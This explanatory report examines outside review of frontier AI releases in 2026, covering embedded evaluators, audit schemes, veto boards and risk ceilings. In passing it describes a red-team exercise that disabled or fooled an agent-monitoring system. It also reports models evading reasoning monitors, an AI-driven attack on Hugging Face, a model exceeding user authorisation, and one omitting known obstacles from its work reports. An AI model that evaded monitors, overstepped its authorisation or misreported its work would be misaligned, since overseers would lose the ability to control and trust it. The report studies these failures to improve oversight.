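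METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test the software that watches for severe misbehaviour by AI agents. Acting in place of an agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to succeed. A reviewer could not have learned either of these things by reading a description of the software.

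This conclusion may not last, because it depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its plans. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of that reasoning. This does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could evade Anthropic's monitors, but a reviewer would need to repeat the exercise as models improve.

Access to internal data did not remove the uncertainty in METR's acceleration study. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers received internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes disagreement and uncertainty within the team. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were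 also very uncertain about it. More documents would not necessarily have resolved disagreement about how to interpret the existing ones.

Access also helps only as far as reviewers have the capacity to use it. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October went to six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His company sells security services and may gain from demand for more auditing, but the concern is reasonable. Anthropic's second search produced 9.2 million transcripts that needed a closer look, and the company used Claude to read them.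 Any outside team would also need AI to read that many, and would then have to measure how often the AI missed something.

Deeper access helps a reviewer most with questions they can answer from records, such as whether a filter was switched on, whether staff objected to a release, or whether the company dropped a test after a bad result. It helps much less in predicting how a model will behave when it has new tools and detects no monitoring. Anthropic's researchers have complete access to their models and still list this kind of uncertainty among the limits of their risk report.

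## What outside review of AI releases exists, and what has it changed?

By December 2026 several outside organisations were testing frontier models, and a few had staff working inside the developers. They worked with the developers' consent, and none could stop a release. Their best-documented effects are repaired safeguards and better public information. When developers held a model back, they usually cited their own tests.

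### Testing shortly before release

Most outside testing has taken place when a model was nearly finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the purpose of this testing is to confirm the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence about them. The British government's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, both do such tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) praises OpenAI and other companies for letting both bodies test models before release, which the companies could have refused to do.

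Private assessors work on similar terms. In June METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

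Assessors often have very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then received only four days. Several assessors have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

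Suppose a team has a 10% chance each day of finding an existing serious weakness. Its chance of finding it is about 34% in four days and about 88% in 20. If a developer allows only four days and the team finds nothing serious, the developer can still truthfully say that independent experts tested its model and found nothing serious.

More testing days at the end of development would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the causes of the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do serious damage during internal deployment, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. Some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where agents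 run. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the breach supports its point about timing.

### Working inside the developers

METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI in a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The company received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what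 it had redacted.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers first had two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

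In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools. Accenture could therefore lose that work if it wrote a damaging report, and the two companies' press releases did not mention the conflict. METR, whose staff gained similar access to Anthropic in October, has no comparable business.

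Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI named four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is sensible when the finding would help an attacker. But it can also leave users unaware that a product they are using is faulty, so the length of the delay matters.

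On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. These steps are voluntary, and the accord does not require the auditor's approval for a release, so a company can ignore the auditor's advice and still keep its promise.

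### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are research groups that assess AI models. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
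| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models saved at different stages of the run, records of their behaviour and monitoring records |
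| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether hard tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within one training run. Mother Jones notes a footnote in which OpenAI admits that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR also provisionally agreed on another assessment of monitoring, without settling its scope.

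Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of the pilot. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

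Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear complaints about access. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was dangerous, it could tell the committee but not the public. This matters because an unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and the people at risk outside OpenAI would not have received such a warning.

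The conditions for Apollo Research are similar, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so in the report and explain how this limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

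This right improves on the summer trial, whose assessors could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers will now be able to tell a clean result from one with a large gap in the evidence, even if they don't know what is missing. The right may also give OpenAI a reason to refuse less often, since each refusal could appear in a published report.

### Do the agreements keep Altman's promise?

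Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi agrees, and adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors and useful questions. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

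Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives two examples of the difference. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The company would therefore know about the contact before the employee could discuss doubts about a release in any depth. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, so an assessor could not find doubts that employees shared there.

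OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. The agreements offer more than a few days with a finished model, especially the training records. But the critics are right about the September promise, which did not say that OpenAI would choose which claims mattered.

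The critics have interests too. Mother Jones discloses in its article that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, and Balesni is in dispute with his former employer. Neither the lawsuit nor the dispute changes the published terms, which Transluce and Apollo Research describe in much the same way.

The assessors' independence also varies. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work, which is fair because the project is meant mainly to help OpenAI debug its models. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with such employees. Assessors with no ties would be hard to find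 in a field of a few dozen organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off periods".

Nobody can yet say whether these agreements will change a release. Transluce starts in early December, so its six weeks end in mid-January 2027. Apollo Research's four months would run until mid-March even if it started on the day of the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November without waiting for either. OpenAI and Transluce hope to do a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, of how alignment test results affect release decisions.

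### Audits and approval in law

An audit required by law would be harder for a developer to avoid than a voluntary one, but most audits don't decide whether a particular model may go into use. A periodic auditor checks how the company works, perhaps once a year, while an approving reviewer must give consent before each release can go ahead. If a developer releases a model at the start of every second month, beginning in January, and has an audit at the end of December, people will have used that year's models for an average of seven months by the time of the audit.

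In a periodic audit, the auditor can look at internal use and at models nobody plans to release, and isn't under pressure from waiting customers to finish in four days. An auditor who returns every year can also see harm that appeared after an earlier decision and compare it with what the company expected.

In September 2026 NPR reported that no law yet required developers to have outside evaluations, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended them. Illinois's SB 315 may be an exception, since it concerns outside audits of large developers, but such audits differ from approval before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that assessors have so little time because the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

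California legislators have considered two bills on private review of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits, but developers could still release models without a certificate. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and it concerns their conduct more than the timing of releases. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted laws under which independent verification organisations would check AI companies' work.

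New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a state office will oversee them. Like California's SB-53, it makes developers disclose more, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model.

The European Commission has more direct power under the AI Act. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the company to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. These powers began to apply in August 2026. They amount to a veto after release, which may work well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. They are much weaker against published weights and, like a British veto, against internal use in California.

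Courts may also intervene after harm occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the four agreements. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are one side's allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which no voluntary assessor can do.

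### Models that developers held back in 2026

Developers delayed or restricted several prominent models during the year. The third column gives the cause as far as it is public.

| Model | What the developer did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In April, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | Internal testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | In September, OpenAI released it in stages and limited access to its full hacking abilities | Internal testing, after an incident had led to stricter controls |
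| Muse | Meta delayed its launch | Safety and security concerns, according to Meta; who raised them is unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October | Internal testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | In November, OpenAI released both after changing which dangerous requests they refuse | Internal testing |
| Existing OpenAI and Anthropic models | In December, both companies announced stronger safeguards against attacks on cryptography | Internal testing, with the US government consulted on disclosure |

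GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping its own product. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up revenue from a nearly finished model, but the company was under close public attention after the summer's incidents and might have released the same model if it had faced less attention.

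GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. thezvi reports that it was OpenAI's first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for speeding up AI research, and that it also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had found that the model was easier to talk out of its safeguards than before, a problem the company partly corrected, and that the model's reports on its work more often left out known obstacles. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

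The December case involved models already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported this to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models. The government influenced what the public learned, but the companies did not say in the statement that it ordered a change to any model.

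### Releases that outside doubts did not stop

AISI, an advisory reviewer, ran out of time to properly test the final version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.) Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

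The repair may have worked even though AISI could not check it. But OpenAI had a commercial incentive to believe that it did, and AISI had no such incentive. Binding review would have delayed the release until AISI could run another test. If that took a week, society would have lost a week of the model's benefits, but AISI might have found a remaining weakness before attackers did.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after SecureBio had received a fifth of the time that AEF-1 suggests. This is a weaker example, because a shortage of time is not a warning about the model, but it does show that OpenAI did not require a full outside assessment of biological risk before release.

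In other cases, outside review had useful results that a list of delayed releases would miss. After METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, the company said it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the repairs. METR's request for material also led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in by its models.

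### How much the cases can prove

Internal testing appears in five of the table's six rows, and no row includes an outside finding. But the table is incomplete. It omits the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, so a government or an outside reviewer may have stopped a model in a case it doesn't cover.

Developers also choose which delays to disclose and how to explain them. A company that postpones a model because it is too slow or too expensive to run may cite safety instead, and one that responds to an outsider's warning may credit its own staff. Suppose internal tests delay ten releases in one year and outside findings delay five. If developers disclose eight of the first group and one of the second, internal testing will appear to have caused eight times as many delays as outside review, when it caused twice as many.

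Nobody knows what would have happened to these models without outside review. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, or its staff might have tested it more carefully because they expected METR to read their records. Comparing developers with and without outside assessors would not settle the question, because the companies that invite assessors may already be more cautious or may have had more incidents to explain.

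Effective review can reduce the number of releases that a reviewer visibly stops, because developers may drop dangerous systems before submitting them. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous systems and the reviewer catches half of those it sees. If the developer submits all ten, the reviewer stops five and the other five reach the public. If the developer expects a serious review and drops eight beforehand, the reviewer stops only one and one reaches the public. But a reviewer whom developers ignore would also stop few releases, so telling an effective reviewer from an ignored one requires knowing which systems developers considered and abandoned.

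## How could review be designed to work?

A reviewer can fail because it depends on the developer, sees too little, cannot stop a release, has no clear standard, or doesn't look far enough ahead. Most proposals address only one or two of these faults, so a good design would have to combine several proposals. Researchers devised some of them for AI and borrowed others from auditing, nuclear power and banking. Few have been tried at a frontier developer, so most of the evidence comes from theory and from those other fields.

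### Independence and access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet accepted standards. The auditors would have secure access to confidential material and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and its safety decisions. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

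Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so the proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's word, and assess risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
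| 3 | Take even less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out major deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If every audit report had to state its level, a developer could not pass off a short test as a full investigation. But only the first two levels are feasible, so even a good audit cannot rule out that the developer has misled the auditor about something important.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a developer or moving from one to an auditor. A non-profit would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

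The main practical difficulty is a shortage of auditors. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The Forum is an industry body, so it has an interest in a slow start, but assessors have also struggled with time and staff, which supports the point. Several of the 48 people who wrote the auditing proposal work for organisations that would do the audits, so they also have an interest in whether it is adopted.

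An independent audit can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change how employers behave. An audit of frontier AI that covered only public releases could also be too narrow.

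The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about assessors who work inside a developer. More than 100 people signed it in September, including Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

- Developers do not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what the evaluators find.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
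- Evaluators can talk directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on avoiding them.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

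OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 met some of these conditions but limited the assessors' access and what they could publish. Transluce accepted such limits, although its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. Assessors may therefore not get these conditions unless a law requires them.

Apollo Research published its own framework that month, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, in which evaluators check specific claims and report the results publicly. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would detect any agent that tried to disable the monitoring. The evaluator would look for a case where an agent could do so undetected. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine the training run, including saved versions of the model, the tasks and rewards it learned from, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

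Checking a precise claim is easier than judging whether a model is "safe", and the review of DeepMind's safety case showed how much time a vague claim can waste. But the developer may choose claims that are true but unimportant. For example, its monitors may catch 99% of simulated attacks and still not cover the internal tool where a real attack would begin. The evaluator or a public standard therefore needs to specify which claims the developer must make.

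### Who chooses and pays the assessor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies in 2025, that would have been between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

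Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. The best evidence for their remedy is the experiment in Gujarat, but a fund that copied only the experiment's central payment might achieve much less.

Rotation works badly when there are few assessors. If only three organisations can assess a frontier model and each developer needs two at a time, every new pair must include at least one that has just served. Members of a voluntary fund can stop contributing if they dislike the results. The risk is greater if the Frontier Model Forum sets up the fund, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest it should. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but no fund can make a developer open its files to an assessor. METR refuses payment for evaluations but still has to negotiate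 for access.

### The power to stop a release

A reviewer with no veto can still publish its findings. Publishing requires no new law, and a mistaken report does not keep a useful model from the public. But publication restrains a developer only if bad publicity would cost more than the release is worth. If a release would earn the developer $5 billion and a critical report would cost it $1 billion in sales, the developer releases the model anyway.

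American nuclear weapons facilities have a slightly stronger arrangement. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right of access, and the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers this too weak for AGI and proposes a board with binding power. Her design is for a hypothetical project in which the US government would control AGI development, so applying it to private companies goes beyond what she proposed.

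Congress would give the board its authority. The board's members would be civilian experts with the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before training began, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and whenever the model received new permissions. A simple majority could approve minor, reversible decisions, but important steps that might be irreversible would need a larger majority.

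Suppose a board has seven members, and each independently judges a system correctly 80% of the time.

| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 14.8% |

Requiring one more vote prevents most false approvals but makes false rejections more than four times as common. If 5% of systems are dangerous, the extra vote is worth requiring only if the harm from a dangerous system is more than about 76 times the benefit of a safe one. The harm could be that large if a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people build weapons, but it is unlikely to be in a small trial that the developer can end in an hour.

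These figures assume that the members make independent mistakes. If all seven read the same misleading report, they may all be wrong, and requiring a larger majority would not help much. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a strict board would probably have to order pauses. Finding members would also be hard, because most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

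Public licensing would go further by requiring every developer to get permission from a public authority. Some recent American proposals described by the Center for Democracy and Technology call for a government body that would approve AI systems before release. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a similar system for nuclear power, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant, requires emergency plans, and expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

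A licence binds all rivals within the country equally, which an agreement with one developer cannot do. But licensing can require a large staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 employees for 54 plants, or about 55 per plant, while METR had six people with employee-level access at Anthropic. Even a long review is also short compared with the decades a reactor runs, whereas a developer might be ready to replace an AI model by the end of a six-month review.

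One way to limit any single body's power is to have one body set the standard and another apply it. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set risk thresholds alone.

### How much harm to accept

A reviewer with a veto still has to know when to use it. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they studied scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

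Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, suggest estimating the expected harm under each way of releasing a model. For each type of attack, the annual harm is

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual harm is $100 million. If public access to a model doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the harm would be $400 million, so the model would add $300 million.

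The reviewer then multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor for each release condition. Public access through an API has a factor of 1. Access for vetted customers has a lower factor, and publishing the weights can have a higher one because users can remove the safeguards. If vetting reduced exposure to 5% of the public level, the model in the example would add $15 million in harm instead of $300 million. The reviewer can therefore address excessive deployment directly, by calculating how far the developer would have to restrict access.

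Anterola and colleagues apply it to cyberattacks, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. With their illustrative values, a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion of harm only if the developer cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. But the $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so if the added harm is proportional to that figure, the permitted exposure could be anywhere from 7.5% to 0.75%.

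The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB-53, where it refers to damage from one incident, while the calculation adds up a year of attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also say the method should inform thresholds but not decide releases by itself, and that there is too little evidence on biological weapons to give any figure.

The calculation also leaves out benefits, so a limit of $1 billion would block a model that caused $2 billion of harm and prevented $20 billion. Because it measures harm per year, a reviewer who estimates only the first year will miss harm that begins in the third. Repeating the estimate for later years would help, but the inputs would be even less reliable.

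### A monthly ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting the risk that a developer may take each month, including through internal use and training. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that the developer's work in the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. Developers could choose how to comply, for example by using a slower but safer method or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

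Risk adds up even under a 1% ceiling. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project accepts such a high risk in its example because it thinks development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, far higher than the estimates in most surveys of AI researchers.

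Averaging the assessors' estimates also gives one extreme estimate a lot of influence. If three assessors with equal weight put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is about 1.2% and the company must slow down. The median is 0.5%, so the company could continue under a rule based on the median, which makes the choice of rule as important as the choice of ceiling.

The AI Futures Project raises serious objections to its own proposal. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and bias would be hard to prove. A government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. The system might also do too little to encourage research that pays off only in the long run. The ceiling should therefore cover all the risk created in a month, even if the harm would come years later, because otherwise assessors would have a time horizon of one month.

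The same post suggests simpler rules, such as requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. An auditor can check these shares more easily than an estimate of existential risk. But the rules would restrict a careful company as much as a reckless one, and a company could follow them while deploying a dangerous model.

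### When a ceiling and a deadline conflict

A government might promise both to keep risk below a ceiling and to limit delay so that a foreign rival does not take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the government may be unable to keep both promises if safety research is less productive than expected.

He starts from the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, developers would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so they have 30 months in total. The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month.

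Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, and a catastrophe would occur within 11 days on average. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. In Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the companies' computing power goes to safety research. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and proportionally longer if it is less productive.

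| Productivity of safety research, compared with the central case | Shortest time needed | Can both promises hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 69% | 24.9 months | Yes, with a policy Gan describes |
| 60% | 28.6 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34.4 months | No |
| 25% | 68.7 months | No |

Below about 57%, the research alone takes more than 30 months, so no policy can meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling. At 50%, the lowest ceiling anyone could guarantee within the deadline is about an 8% chance of catastrophe a month. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether a policy can meet both, because developers also need computing power to build the more capable models.

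The policy that works at 69% begins with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research. Developers then follow their original path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, they need only an eighth of it, instead of half, to develop at the original speed, and they put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers receive no service from the companies' computing power for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

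These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can tell how large the hazard is. A lower initial risk would not by itself remove the conflict, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same, a lower initial risk would make both promises easier to keep. A government that makes both promises should say in advance which one it will break if research goes badly. If it doesn't, developers will expect it to relax the ceiling.

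### Making reviewers and developers look further ahead

Several measures could lengthen time horizons. They act on different people, and some have never been part of a detailed proposal for AI.

| Measure | Whose decisions it affects | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Long fixed terms | Reviewer | Central banking |
| Deferred pay | Reviewer | Banking |
| Liability and insurance | Developer | Long used elsewhere, and proposed for AI |
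| Approvals that expire | Both | Proposed for AI audits |
| Staged release with repeat review | Both | Medicine, and proposed for AI |
| Bond posted before deployment | Developer | Insurance markets, and proposed for AGI |

Governors of the US Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years. In the earlier example of harm that begins after eight quarters, a reviewer who counts only what happens before their term ends will ask for a test only if at least 9.2 quarters remain. That reviewer would ask for the test during about the first 43% of a four-year term, or the first 84% of a 14-year term. If a board had seven members with 14-year terms and replaced one every two years, at most two would be too close to leaving to ask for the test, and the other five could outvote them. But a long term also protects a reviewer who is incompetent or whose knowledge of AI is out of date.

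Deferred pay would withhold part of a reviewer's salary for several years, as European banks must do with part of their senior staff's bonuses. If the reviewer lost the money whenever an approved system caused harm, the safest choice would be to reject everything. Rewarding accurate forecasts would be better. The reviewer would record a probability of harm *q*, and the penalty would be the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A reviewer who believes the probability is *p* minimizes their expected penalty by reporting *q* = *p*.

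Scoring a reviewer's forecasts works for common harms but hardly at all for rare ones. If the true chance of disaster is 1% and the reviewer reports 0.1%, the expected squared-error penalty rises by only 0.009², or 0.000081, which is about $8 on a $100,000 bonus. Nobody can score the forecasts for systems the reviewer rejected, because nobody learns what those systems would have done.

Liability makes the developer pay for later harm, and insurance can bring that cost forward to the day of release. In the same example, deploying without a test causes an expected harm of 32 over 24 quarters, so a fair insurance premium would be at least 32, more than the 24 the system earns in that time. After a clean test, the premium would fall almost to zero, so the developer would choose to test. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer such discounts for independent assessment, but recognise that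 AI is hard to insure because it could harm very many people at once. Without insurance, a developer that goes bankrupt pays little, even if the law is strict.

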